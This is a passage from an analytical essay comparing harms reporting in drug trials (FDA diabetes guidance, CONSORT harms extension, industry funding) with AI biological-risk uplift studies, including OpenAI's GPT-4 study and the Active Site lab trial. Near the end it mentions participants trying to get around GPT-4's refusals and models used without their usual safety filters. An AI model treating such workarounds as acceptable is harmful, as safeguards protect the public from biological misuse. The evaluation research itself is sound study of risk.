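| 1.1 (0.76 to 1.6) | No | Approval possible, with a further trial afterwards |
| 1.0 (0.83 to 1.2) | No | No further heart trial generally needed |
| 1.5 (1.29 to 1.75) | Yes | Not reassuring, although the upper limit is below 1.8 |

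The first row shows a trial with three heart attacks among 300 people in each group. Before 2008, its sponsor could have reported no significant increase and left critics to prove a harm. Under the guidance, the sponsor had to prove that any harm was smaller than the margin, which was harder with a small trial. This gave the sponsor a commercial reason to enrol more people, follow them for longer and include those at high risk, because each adds events and narrows the interval.

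If a drug has no effect on the heart, a sponsor needs about 90 events in total for an 80% chance of getting the upper limit below 1.8, and about 460 for a limit below 1.3. If 1% of participants have an event each year, a trial needs 46,000 patient-years to record 460 events, for example 11,500 people followed for four years. If 3% do, it needs a third as many. The FDA therefore asked sponsors to include patients at higher risk, such as older people and those with advanced diabetes or kidney damage, who would also take the drug in practice. It also suggested that trials would have to last longer than the usual three to six months.

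Careless work could still help a sponsor. If staff record chest pains from other causes as heart attacks in both groups, the extra events narrow the confidence interval and pull the ratio towards 1. The FDA therefore wanted an independent committee to adjudicate events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. It also asked for the analysis plan and the data sets so that its own staff could check the result.

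The margins were a compromise between safety and cost. A drug that raised the risk by 20% could pass the stricter margin if its trial was large enough. Given to a million people with a 1% annual risk, that drug would cause 2,000 extra events a year. The document was formally advice, although the trial after approval would be a legal requirement.

### What the trials found, and the 2020 draft

Sponsors completed many cardiovascular trials in response. By March 2020, none had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked arteries, such as heart attacks, and some had found a reduction. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, notes that the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* reports that a 2015 trial also showed a beneficial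 effect on heart failure from a drug in empagliflozin's class, which led companies to run separate trials for that condition. The trials were required in order to look for a harm, but they also produced evidence of benefits that short trials of blood glucose would almost certainly have missed.

The absence of harmful results can support two opposite views of the guidance. New diabetes drugs may have been safe for the heart, making the trials an expensive precaution. Or companies may have dropped risky drugs early because they knew that a large trial would reveal the harm. We can't tell which from the completed trials, since they include only drugs that sponsors were willing to test.

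In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether its 2008 recommendations were still appropriate. The advisers stressed the need for enough safety data before approval, but wanted later trials to depend on warning signs about a particular drug rather than on one rule for all drugs. The agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and dropped both margins in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft published for comment that March. The draft instead proposed at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug in the main trials before approval, with at least 1,500 people treated for a year and 500 for two years. At least 1,200 would have to be over 65 or have heart disease or moderate to severe kidney disease. The draft kept independent adjudication of cardiovascular events.

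The draft's minimums are well above ICH's, but trials that only just meet them cannot exclude a moderate increase in risk. Suppose the comparison groups also have 4,000 patient-years and 1% of people have a cardiovascular event each year. The trials would record about 80 events, and if these were split equally between the groups, the confidence interval would run from about 0.65 to 1.55. Its upper end would be below the old margin of 1.8 but above the one of 1.3. Under the 2020 approach, a sponsor whose early data show no warning sign may never have to narrow the interval further.

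## The CONSORT harms extension: whether a reporting guideline changed practice

The FDA's 2008 guidance pushed sponsors to run larger trials. Medical journals cannot do that, because a trial is usually over by the time they receive an article about it, but they can require the article to describe harms fully. Their main tool is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what an article about a randomized trial should contain. In 2004 the group behind CONSORT published extra recommendations on harms, known as the harms extension. Its effect on reporting also matters for AI developers, since the proposed STREAM standard takes clinical reporting guidelines as an example.

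Much of the case for the extension came from a survey published three years earlier. In *Completeness of safety reporting in randomized trials*, Ioannidis and Lau (2001) examined reports of 192 drug trials, with 130,074 patients in total, across seven areas of medicine, including HIV, heart attacks and rheumatoid arthritis. Only 39% of the reports adequately defined the severity of patients' adverse effects, and 29% did so for abnormal laboratory results. According to AHRQ (2001), the US agency that supported the study, 75% gave the number of patients in each group who stopped treatment because of toxic effects, but only 46% gave the specific reasons.

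The reports devoted a median of 0.3 of a page to safety results, about as much as to the contributors' names and affiliations. Page length is a crude measure, since a good table can fit into a third of a page. Safety also took up a slightly smaller share of the results section when the trial had found a significant benefit. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), but authors reporting a benefit may have been less interested in harms.

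### What the 2004 extension asked for

The 2001 version of CONSORT had 22 items, only one about adverse events. In *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials*, Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues (2004) added ten recommendations. The group drafted them after a 2003 meeting that the drug companies Merck and Abbott helped to fund, and published them seven weeks after Merck withdrew rofecoxib.

The recommendations follow the order of an article. If a trial collected data on harms, the title or abstract should mention it, and so should the introduction. The methods section should define the adverse events and explain how the researchers collected and analysed them. The results should cover withdrawals, the number of people in each analysis, the risk of each event in each group, and any subgroup analyses of harms. The discussion should weigh harms against benefits. The table shows three of the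 recommendations in use.

| Recommendation | Invented sentence that falls short | Invented sentence that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how staff collected information on harms | "We monitored adverse events throughout the trial." | "At weeks 2, 4 and 8, a nurse who did not know the treatment asked about any health problems, then put 14 set questions about sexual function. We recorded events until 30 days after the last tablet." |
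| Describe withdrawals due to harms in each group | "Few patients withdrew because of adverse events." | "Eleven of 150 patients on the drug stopped because of adverse events (six nausea, three rash, two suicidal thoughts), as did four of 150 on placebo (all nausea)." |
| Give the risk of each event in each group, with its severity | "The drug was generally well tolerated." | "Severe headache affected 9 of 150 patients on the drug (6%) and 3 of 150 on placebo (2%)." |

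Ioannidis and colleagues use stomach ulcers to show why the first recommendation in the table matters. Trials that compared the newer, gentler anti-inflammatory drugs with older ones reported more than ten times as many ulcers as trials that compared the older drugs with placebo. The trials of the newer drugs regularly examined participants' stomachs with a camera and used a broader definition of an ulcer. Their sponsors presumably had the same reason to look hard for ulcers as Merck did in VIGOR.

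The first example on the extension's list of poor reporting practices is "generally well tolerated", the phrase the 2001 article on Study 329 used about paroxetine. The list also includes reporting only events above a frequency threshold, reporting only those that differ significantly between groups, and counting mild and severe cases together. Ioannidis and colleagues also wanted authors to write "harms" instead of the more reassuring "safety". In a database of 375,143 entries on trials, they found "safety" in 23,415 titles, but "harm" in the relevant sense in only five titles of trial reports or abstracts.

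### The 2022 revision and CONSORT 2025

The 2004 extension was a separate document, and some of its recommendations combined several items. The recommendation on collecting harms information covered the method, the timing, how staff judged causes, how intensively they looked for harms, and any rules for stopping the trial. An author could report just one of these and appear to have complied.

The 2022 revision, by Junqueira and colleagues, therefore put harms into the main checklist, modifying 13 existing items and adding three. Of the 211 people who answered the first survey for the revision, 67% preferred this to a separate extension.

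Most of the modifications only add the words "benefits and harms", but even that can change what authors have to report. They now have to give the dates of follow-up for harms as well as benefits. Under this rule, the VIGOR article would have had to disclose the earlier cut-off for heart attacks.

Under the first new item, authors should explain how they identified outcomes they had not planned to measure and how they selected the ones to report. Under the second, they should explain why they left any outcome out and say where readers can find the data. Authors who listed five of a quetiapine trial's 316 types of adverse event would have to account for the other 311. Under the third item, authors should report zero events if they observed no harms. Otherwise readers can't tell whether no harms occurred or nobody looked for them.

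The revision also covers run-in periods, which the 2004 recommendations did not mention. Junqueira and colleagues want authors to report harms from every phase of a trial, including the run-in. They cite a study of 25 trials with run-ins. Nearly all the trial reports gave incomplete accounts of the run-in, usually because they lacked a description of the people excluded.

The main CONSORT statement of 2025 also gives more space to harms. *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) includes an item on how researchers defined and assessed harms. Authors should separate the harms they checked for in everyone from those they recorded only when patients mentioned them. For the second kind, they should also state who coded the events and whether the coders knew which treatment each patient had received. Under this item, the Study 329 authors would have had to explain how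 suicidal gestures came to be coded as "emotional lability".

Under another item, authors should report "all harms or unintended events in each group". The 2010 version called for "all important harms", which let authors decide what was important. *Harms*, from the EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, strongly discourages thresholds in its explanation of the new item and suggests putting the full list in supplementary material. But the abstract still needs to include only "important" harms, so authors keep their discretion over the part of an article that most people read, and often the only part they can read without paying.

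### Reporting before and after 2004

*Time to improve the reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials* (Junqueira, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 reviews that had scored articles against the 2004 recommendations. The table shows the share of articles that met eight of the ten. The last column leaves out one large review of complementary medicine, for reasons explained below.

| What the article should contain | Up to 2004 (552 trials) | After 2004 (1,201 trials) | After 2004, without complementary medicine review (996 trials, estimated) |
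|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in the title or abstract | 47% | 54% | 60% |
| Definitions of adverse events | 29% | 40% | 48% |
| How staff collected information on harms | 45% | 44% | 49% |
| Plans for presenting and analysing harms | 37% | 31% | 36% |
| Withdrawals due to harms | 45% | 53% | 57% |
| Number of people in each analysis of harms | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| Risk of each event in each group | 49% | 69% (996 trials) | 69% |
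| Balanced discussion of benefits and harms | 56% | 58% (996 trials) | 58% |

Average compliance with the ten recommendations rose from about 39% to 45%, which Junqueira and colleagues called only a slight improvement. They wrote that all but one item seemed to improve, but their table shows that compliance fell for two, the item on collecting information about harms and the item on analysing it.

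Reporting improved most for the risk of each event and the number of people analysed. These figures are already in the sponsor's database, so adding them to an article takes little effort. Descriptions of how staff looked for harms improved little or not at all, although readers need them to judge whether a low count of harms is reassuring.

Even these modest changes partly reflect which trials the reviewers happened to include. For two of the recommendations, the later period has only 996 trials because one review, covering 205 trials, did not score them. Its size matches that of a review of acupuncture, massage and herbal medicine trials, whose articles did badly on most other recommendations. Excluding that review from every recommendation, as in the last column, raises the later figure for collecting information from 44% to about 49%, which turns a small decline into a small improvement.

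A smaller before-and-after comparison scored 68 trials on 18 points taken from the extension. The 25 trials published from 1990 to 2004 met an average of 4.4 points, and the 43 published from 2005 to 2014 met 4.7. The share of articles that mentioned adverse events in the title or abstract fell from 48% (12 of 25) to 14% (6 of 43).

If this were the only measure, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But it is the most extreme of 18 measures, 12 of which rose, so it is less remarkable. The published table's totals also add up only if 6 of the 25 earlier articles described withdrawals due to harms, not 1 as the table lists. Since 14 of the 43 later articles did so, the corrected figure would mean a modest rise, from 24% to 33%.

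Neither comparison had a control group of journals or authors that the extension did not reach, so we should be as cautious about crediting it with the improvements as about concluding that it made authors drop harms from their abstracts. The withdrawal of rofecoxib drew attention to harms just as the extension appeared. The main CONSORT checklist already promoted a diagram that shows how many participants left each group and why, which may explain the better reporting of withdrawals and of the numbers analysed. The later trials may also have tested different drugs in different patients.

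A better study would compare changes in journals that required the extension with changes in similar journals that did not. An editor could also randomly assign submitted manuscripts to a check of their harms reporting and compare the published articles. For the main CONSORT checklist, Junqueira and colleagues cite a review that compared articles in journals that endorsed the checklist with articles in journals that did not. Of its 81 pooled comparisons, 69 favoured the endorsing journals. This is encouraging, but journals that endorse a checklist may also be more careful in other ways. A similar comparison for the harms extension would be difficult because so few journals adopted it.

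### How complete reporting is in practice

Surveys without a before-and-after comparison can still show how far articles fall short of the extension. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) reviewed seven assessments covering almost 800 trials. It did not examine changes over time, and three of the assessments included trials older than the extension.

The results varied widely. An assessment of blood pressure trials found that 10% of articles adequately described how staff collected information on harms, while an assessment of drug trials in six leading journals found that 89% did. The share that adequately defined adverse events ranged from 0% to 59%. Leading journals may well publish better reports, but the assessors also applied different standards. Some gave a single verdict on each recommendation, and others scored its parts separately. Only two of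 the seven assessments definitely kept the assessors from knowing who had written and published the articles.

Later studies that looked for a specific description of the collection method found much lower figures, even in leading journals. *Quality of reporting of harms in randomised controlled trials of pharmacological interventions* (Hadi, McHugh and Conaghan, 2017) examined rheumatoid arthritis trials published from 2011 to 2016 and found that 29% of the articles described how staff had collected the data. The review by Phillips and colleagues also found 29%.

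The most recent survey found the same share. *Inadequate Reporting of Harm From Randomized Clinical Trials in Top Medical Publications* (Zheng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined 175 placebo-controlled drug trials published in five leading general medical journals in 2022 and 2023. In 29% of them, the article mentioned how researchers had collected data on harms that patients feel as symptoms. The exact match is a coincidence, since each study used its own definition, but the figures don't suggest progress.

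Hadi and colleagues also found that about 86% of the rheumatoid arthritis articles reported how many people in each group withdrew because of adverse events, but only 26% described the events. The corresponding figures in the 2001 survey were 75% and 46%. The two surveys covered different drugs and may have judged the descriptions differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that descriptions became less common. It does suggest that readers in 2016 still often weren't told which adverse events had led patients to withdraw.

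Some of the supposed failures are less serious. 86% of the trials used only descriptive statistics for harms, without testing the difference between groups. Zheng and colleagues count this as a weakness, but the 2004 extension called it "perfectly appropriate" for most trials, because they are too small for useful tests. It is more worrying that only 45% of the articles in the 2025 survey discussed the balance of benefits and harms.

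None of the 175 articles cited the 2004 extension. This is weak evidence that the authors ignored it, since people can follow a checklist without citing it. The 2022 revision did not appear in print until April 2023, so most of these articles were published too early to show whether it changed practice.

### Whether journals enforced the extension

Journals probably never told most authors about the extension. Hodkinson and colleagues cite a survey of 116 health research journals, 41 of which provided instructions online. Nineteen of the 41 mentioned the main CONSORT checklist and none mentioned the harms extension. A decade later, according to Junqueira and colleagues, more than 500 journals endorsed CONSORT but only a small fraction endorsed its extensions.

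A journal can also endorse CONSORT without enforcing it. On the CONSORT form, authors enter the page on which they reported each item. An editor who doesn't check the page knows only that the author claims to have complied. Even an editor who does check may accept "we recorded adverse events at each visit" as an adequate description of how staff collected the data.

Hodkinson and colleagues could not tell whether reporting was poor because authors did not know about the extension or because journals and reviewers did not apply it. Either way, the studies mostly show what happens when a guideline is voluntary and few journals mention it. They provide little evidence of what the same recommendations could achieve if editors rejected or returned incomplete articles.

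CONSORT 2025 should provide a better test. The *BMJ*, *JAMA* and the *Lancet* all published it, and the EQUATOR Network notes that many journals require a completed checklist at submission. If the share of articles that describe how staff collected data on harms stays near 29% in these journals, authors can no longer plausibly say they didn't know about a separate document. It is probably too early to judge, because many trials now being published began years before the new version.

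### What a checklist can repair

Full compliance would solve problems that arise when authors leave out information they have. The sponsor of a quetiapine trial has the complete list of adverse events and can put it in a supplement. Authors can also give the dates on which they stopped counting each outcome, name the coding dictionary, and report how many people left during the run-in, all without adding patients or visits.

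A reporting checklist cannot recover events that staff never recorded. In the earlier hypothetical trial where only one patient in five complained of sexual dysfunction, an article that followed the checklist perfectly would explain that staff had waited for complaints, but it would still omit the other cases.

This limit is deliberate. The EQUATOR Network points out that reporting guidelines do not prescribe how researchers should design or conduct a trial. The 2004 extension includes wording for a trial that gathered no harms data: "the design did not include the collection of any information on harms". An author who used that sentence would be reporting honestly on a trial that could not reveal any harm.

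An honest description is still useful because it lets readers discount a weak result. Reviewers knew on which days the heparin trial's investigators had checked for a clotting disorder, so they could exclude the trial because the checks came too early. Junqueira and colleagues point out that poor monitoring of harms is not evidence that no harms occurred. But readers who discount a trial still don't know whether the drug causes the harm, and finding out requires a new trial.

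A checklist also depends on the author's honesty. An article that claims to list every serious adverse event but omits three still looks complete. Editors can discover the omission only by comparing the article with other records of the trial, as Tang and colleagues did with registry entries.

Reporting rules might improve the trials themselves if sponsors knew in advance that they would have to publish the questions they asked patients. A company might be embarrassed to admit that it hadn't asked about a side effect it had reason to expect. But this incentive can't have been strong so far, since most articles in leading journals have not described the questions at all. The SPIRIT guide to writing protocols is more likely to influence what staff ask, because researchers use it before they enrol the first patient.

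## Whether company funding explains the missing harms

Reporting guidelines have done little to improve articles that leave out harms. Drug companies paid for many of the trials these articles describe, so company funding is an obvious possible cause, but researchers without it might report harms just as badly.

What AI developers can learn from medicine depends on why harms go unreported. If commercial motive causes the omissions, moving dangerous capability tests to evaluators with no stake in the model should prevent most of them. If researchers of every kind neglect harms, independent evaluators may neglect them too. If reporting depends mainly on legal duties, who runs a test matters less than what they have to record and disclose.

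### Benefits, harms and conclusions in the Cochrane review

Cochrane is an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in company-sponsored studies.

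| Finding | Risk ratio, company-sponsored v other (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefit | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

The evidence on benefits and conclusions is fairly consistent. Company-sponsored studies more often favoured the sponsor's product, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The estimate for harms is higher than the one for benefits, but it comes from only four papers, and Cochrane rates this evidence as very low quality. The interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many. Four papers could not have shown whether funding matters, so Cochrane's description of the harms results as "similar"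 is close to the mistake Altman and Bland warned doctors about.

Others have made the opposite error. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open reporting of trials, said the review showed that company studies routinely find "less harms". *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* attributes much the same finding to an earlier edition of the review, which covered 48 papers. If that account is fair, the finding no longer held in the updated review.

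Company-sponsored studies were no worse than others by the usual standards. Cochrane found no difference in the quality of randomization, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and the company studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. However, those standards do not cover several choices that strongly affect the harms a study reports, such as the dose, the comparison drug and the questions staff ask patients.

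*Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists explanations that Lexchin and colleagues suggested in 2003 for companies' favourable results. Companies may fund trials of drugs they already expect to do well, compare drugs at unequal doses, or leave trials unpublished. Rochon and colleagues found that when doses were unequal, the company's drug usually got the higher dose. This should make the drug look more effective, but it should also cause more side effects, which can hurt the sponsor. Merck took this risk with the high dose of rofecoxib in VIGOR.

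Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 edition in August 2026, and newer research still focuses mainly on benefits. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only company funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that find a benefit are probably cited more often, so both figures may be higher than in ordinary trials. COMFIT, a larger database, should allow better comparisons. A preliminary analysis of part of it found odds ratios about 10% lower in commercially funded trials (confidence interval 4% to 16%), according to the Peer Review Congress page *Organizers and Advisory Board*. By the usual convention, a lower odds ratio means a larger apparent benefit.

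### Inhaled steroids: the data and the authors' verdict

Golder and Loke, two of the researchers who later compared published and unpublished reports, had already looked at funding and harms in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data* (2008). They considered an article's data separately from its authors' interpretation. They screened 4,069 records and found only six studies that had compared harms by funding source.

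The evidence on whether company funding affects the reported data was mixed. A survey of 370 trials on many subjects found that those with company sponsors reported adverse effects more completely than the others. For two products, manufacturer-funded studies showed a smaller risk of harm than other studies did, but the researchers devised these subgroup analyses after seeing the data. Four of the six studies found that authors with company funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe, even when their own data showed a significant increase in adverse effects. Golder and Loke concluded that company funding may not be a major threat to the reporting of the data, and were more concerned about how authors interpreted them.

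The most detailed of the six concerned inhaled corticosteroids, which people with asthma use to control inflammation in the lungs. In *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies*, Nieto, Mazon and colleagues (2007) compared 275 studies funded by the drug's manufacturer with 229 that had no drug company funding. According to HealthDay's *Drug Company-Funded Asthma Drug Studies More Positive* (2007), the studies dated from 1993 to 2002, and the possible harms included slower growth, weaker bones and lower levels of the hormone cortisol.

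A significant increase in adverse effects appeared in 34.5% of the manufacturer-funded studies and 65.1% of the others, a ratio of 0.53 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.64). After Nieto and colleagues adjusted for dose and other design features, the difference almost disappeared, with a ratio of 0.94 (0.77 to 1.15). The next table shows how this can happen, assuming that 20% of low-dose studies and 80% of high-dose studies find a significant harm, whoever pays for them.

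| Studies that found a significant harm (invented data) | Company-funded | Other funding |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 15 of 75 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| High dose | 20 of 25 (80%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| All | 35 of 100 (35%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

The companies in this example report their findings honestly at each dose, yet their studies find harms about half as often. Whether this is a bias depends on why they chose the low dose. If doctors mostly prescribe that dose, it was the right one to test. But if the companies chose it to avoid side effects that patients would have in practice, adjusting for dose removes the effect of funding that matters to patients.

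Nieto and colleagues could not tell which was the case for the steroids. Some researchers without company funding may have set out to look for slowed growth, and a high dose would suit that purpose. The adjusted ratio still suggests that manufacturer-funded studies and other studies found harms about equally often when their designs were similar.

The authors' conclusions differed much more. The percentages above imply that about 95 manufacturer-funded studies and 149 others found a significant increase in adverse effects. Among these studies, researchers with manufacturer funding concluded that the drug was safe 3.7 times as often as the others did (confidence interval 2.1 to 6.3). Some of those conclusions may have been right. A slight fall in cortisol without symptoms is compatible with calling a drug safe, and company studies that used lower doses may have found milder effects. But severity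 would have to differ considerably to explain a ratio this large, and a doctor who reads only an article's conclusion will not see the data behind it.

### Poor reporting without a company sponsor

*Identification, collection, and reporting of harms among non-industry-sponsored randomized clinical trials* (Moskowitz, Andersen and colleagues, 2020) examined 40 drug trials in critically ill adults, published in eight leading journals from 2015 to 2018. None of the trials had a company sponsor.

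Of the 40 articles, 73% mentioned adverse events in the title or abstract and 50% did so in the introduction. Only 48% listed and defined the events, 53% described how staff had collected the data, and 35% explained how staff had graded severity. The reviewers scored generously; they usually gave credit for partial compliance, and they counted information in online supplements. Twelve articles reported only serious events.

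Two of the trials tested steroids for septic shock, a life-threatening response to infection. APROCCHSS recorded 1,645 adverse events in 1,241 patients, or about 1.3 per patient. ADRENAL reported 33 in 3,658 patients, or fewer than one per 100. The rate in APROCCHSS was almost 150 times the rate in ADRENAL.

Patients in APROCCHSS were more likely to die than those in ADRENAL, and some received an additional drug, but Moskowitz and colleagues attribute most of the gap in adverse events to differences in reporting. ADRENAL's investigators were to report only events they considered at least possibly related to the treatment. Study 329 showed how unreliable such judgements can be in depressed teenagers, and they are even harder to make in intensive care, where the illness itself often causes organs to fail. ADRENAL's reporting rule therefore left out most of its adverse events, without a drug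 company having to impose it.

Moskowitz and colleagues had no company trials for comparison, so their review cannot show which kind of sponsor reports harms better. The 73% looks better than the 54% in the combined reviews of articles published after 2004, but those reviews used different standards and covered less prominent journals. Intensive care is also an unusual setting. Many of the trials tested drugs that doctors had used for decades, so investigators may have thought the side effects were already well known.

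Independent sponsors can produce excellent data on harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites the Women's Health Initiative, a set of publicly funded American trials that provided important evidence on the heart risks of hormone therapy.

### Regulators require companies to collect safety data

Moskowitz and colleagues left out company trials partly because companies usually run trials to win approval for a drug, which often requires extensive safety monitoring. Companies can also afford more monitoring than most academic researchers. Golder and Loke point out that a company has to collate and accurately report adverse effects to meet regulators' requirements. It therefore has to be ready if an inspector asks how staff recorded and coded each event.

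Some academic trials must meet similar rules, but a university that compares two established treatments seldom intends to submit the results for approval. Moskowitz and colleagues obtained the protocols of 30 trials. Only three protocols named a validated dictionary for adverse events. About half gave investigators guidance on deciding whether the drug had caused an event, and that guidance was usually to use their best judgement.

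Outsiders could correct the published accounts of rofecoxib and Study 329 because the companies had kept detailed records, which many academic trials may lack. A company trial can have detailed records but a poor journal article because a regulator's demand for a full report does not oblige the authors to publish that report in a journal.

### Motive, lack of interest and rules

Commercial motive, rules that differ by sponsor, and a general lack of interest in harms could all contribute to the underreporting. To find out how much each contributes, researchers need comparisons in which the explanations predict different results.

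| Comparison | Prediction if motive is the main cause | Prediction if lack of interest is the main cause | Prediction if rules are the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial's full records and its journal article | The article omits mainly events that count against the sponsor's drug | Omissions have no consistent direction | The article omits whatever no rule requires it to contain |
| Company and independent trials of the same drug and dose | Company trials report fewer harms | Both report harms equally poorly | Company trials have fuller records |
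| A drug tested by its maker and by a rival company | The maker reports fewer harms | No difference | No difference |

*Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* provides some evidence for the first comparison. It compared clinical study reports with registry entries and journal articles on the same vaccine trials. For the harms it examined, the journal articles contained only 31% of the data points in the study reports, and the registry entries contained 38%. Yet the pooled risk ratios from the three sources did not differ much. This comparison was possible for only 31 of the 39 planned analyses of harms, and the other eight might have differed. Still, the result resembles Golder and colleagues' earlier finding that unpublished trials did not consistently show greater risks than published ones.

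The omissions about benefits more clearly favour the drug being tested. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* describes a study by Bero and colleagues of 33 drugs that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. A quarter of the trials were unpublished, mostly those with unfavourable results. When the journal articles differed from the FDA's documents on main outcomes, analyses or conclusions, the vast majority of the differences favoured the new drug. Companies therefore seem to shape what doctors read, but perhaps focus more on benefits than on harms.

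Lack of interest would explain why harms often disappear in both directions, and it extends to researchers who study bias. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* notes that research on flaws in trial methods has mainly examined their effect on benefits. Some unpublished trials also have no company sponsor. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) lists negative results and lack of interest, time or resources among investigators' reasons for not publishing.

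But lack of interest is hard to separate from motive, because academics have motives too. Moskowitz and colleagues suggest that articles neglect a treatment's harms partly because investigators are excited about it. Someone who has spent ten years on a sepsis treatment wants it to work, even if they own no shares in the manufacturer. If company and academic authors report harms equally poorly, both groups may be uninterested in harms, or both may want the treatment to work.

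A better study would obtain the full records of company and independent trials that tested the same drug at similar doses for similar periods. Reviewers who did not know the sponsor could then count the recorded adverse events that each article omitted, separately for the drug and comparison groups. An experiment could test more directly whether funding affects interpretation. Researchers could give the same trial results to many experienced authors, tell a randomly chosen half that the manufacturer was paying for the article, and compare the two groups' conclusions about safety.

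Without such studies, the case that motive matters is strongest for how authors interpret their results. Authors with company funding more often call a drug safe when the data show a significant harm, and neither indifference nor regulatory rules readily explains that. Motive may also affect the choice of dose and design, though innocent reasons could explain the findings of the steroid studies. No good evidence shows that companies publish less complete harms data than others do, and the survey of 370 trials found that their data were more complete. Legal duties are a plausible reason, but none of these studies tested whether they were the cause.

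Most of this evidence is old, and all of it describes averages. If one company in 50 concealed a serious harm, the ratios in Cochrane's review would hardly change, but millions of people might take that company's drug.

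## Two trials of AI help with biology that found no significant effect

Trials of AI assistance raise the same question about funding as drug trials, because companies that sell the models run some of them and outside groups run others. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of whether its model GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats. In February 2026 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a trial of whether AI models helped beginners do laboratory work. Both studies reported no significant overall effect but could not rule out a large one.

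### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly divided each half into 25 people with internet access only and 25 who also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating and releasing a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

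Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant in OpenAI's analysis. GPT-4 had no clear effect on how original the answers were, how long they took or how difficult people found the tasks.

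The larger gain among experts doesn't prove that GPT-4 is more useful to experts, because they had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version, which sometimes refused. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. Some students spent considerable time trying to get around the refusals, so the students' result partly reflects GPT-4's safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

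The scoring may also have hidden some of GPT-4's help. People who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. As Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, someone whose only mistake came early would score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of them would probably be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A difference then counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.1% of the time.

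The correction prevents false alarms but makes real effects much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on one task by 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). With 25 people per group, the type of test OpenAI used would detect this about 80% of the time at the 5% threshold, but only about 25% of the time at the 0.1% threshold.

In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

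Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that it is meant for researchers who test many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also objected that groups of 25 were very small and that a non-significant result cannot prove that there is no effect.

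Marcus is right that total accuracy was the natural main outcome, and a single test of it would need no correction. But OpenAI did not report choosing a main outcome in advance, which drug companies must do, so the uncorrected result is not conclusive either.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin flips all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison assumes the five results were independent, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to get slightly better biologists, it would probably have done better on every task even without GPT-4.

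Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. That gives a risk ratio of 4, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. He also chose this task because its result was striking, and the Bonferroni correction guards against that kind of selection. But his proposed remedy was sound: a larger group of experts and a single test, registered in advance.

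OpenAI acknowledged that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives, and that false negatives are "potentially much more costly" when testing a model's risks. It still used a strict threshold for statistical significance in its main results. Such a threshold is appropriate for a claim that a drug works, but in a test for danger it makes a negative finding easier to report.

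### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A written answer is weak evidence of whether someone could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which tested people in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

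Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

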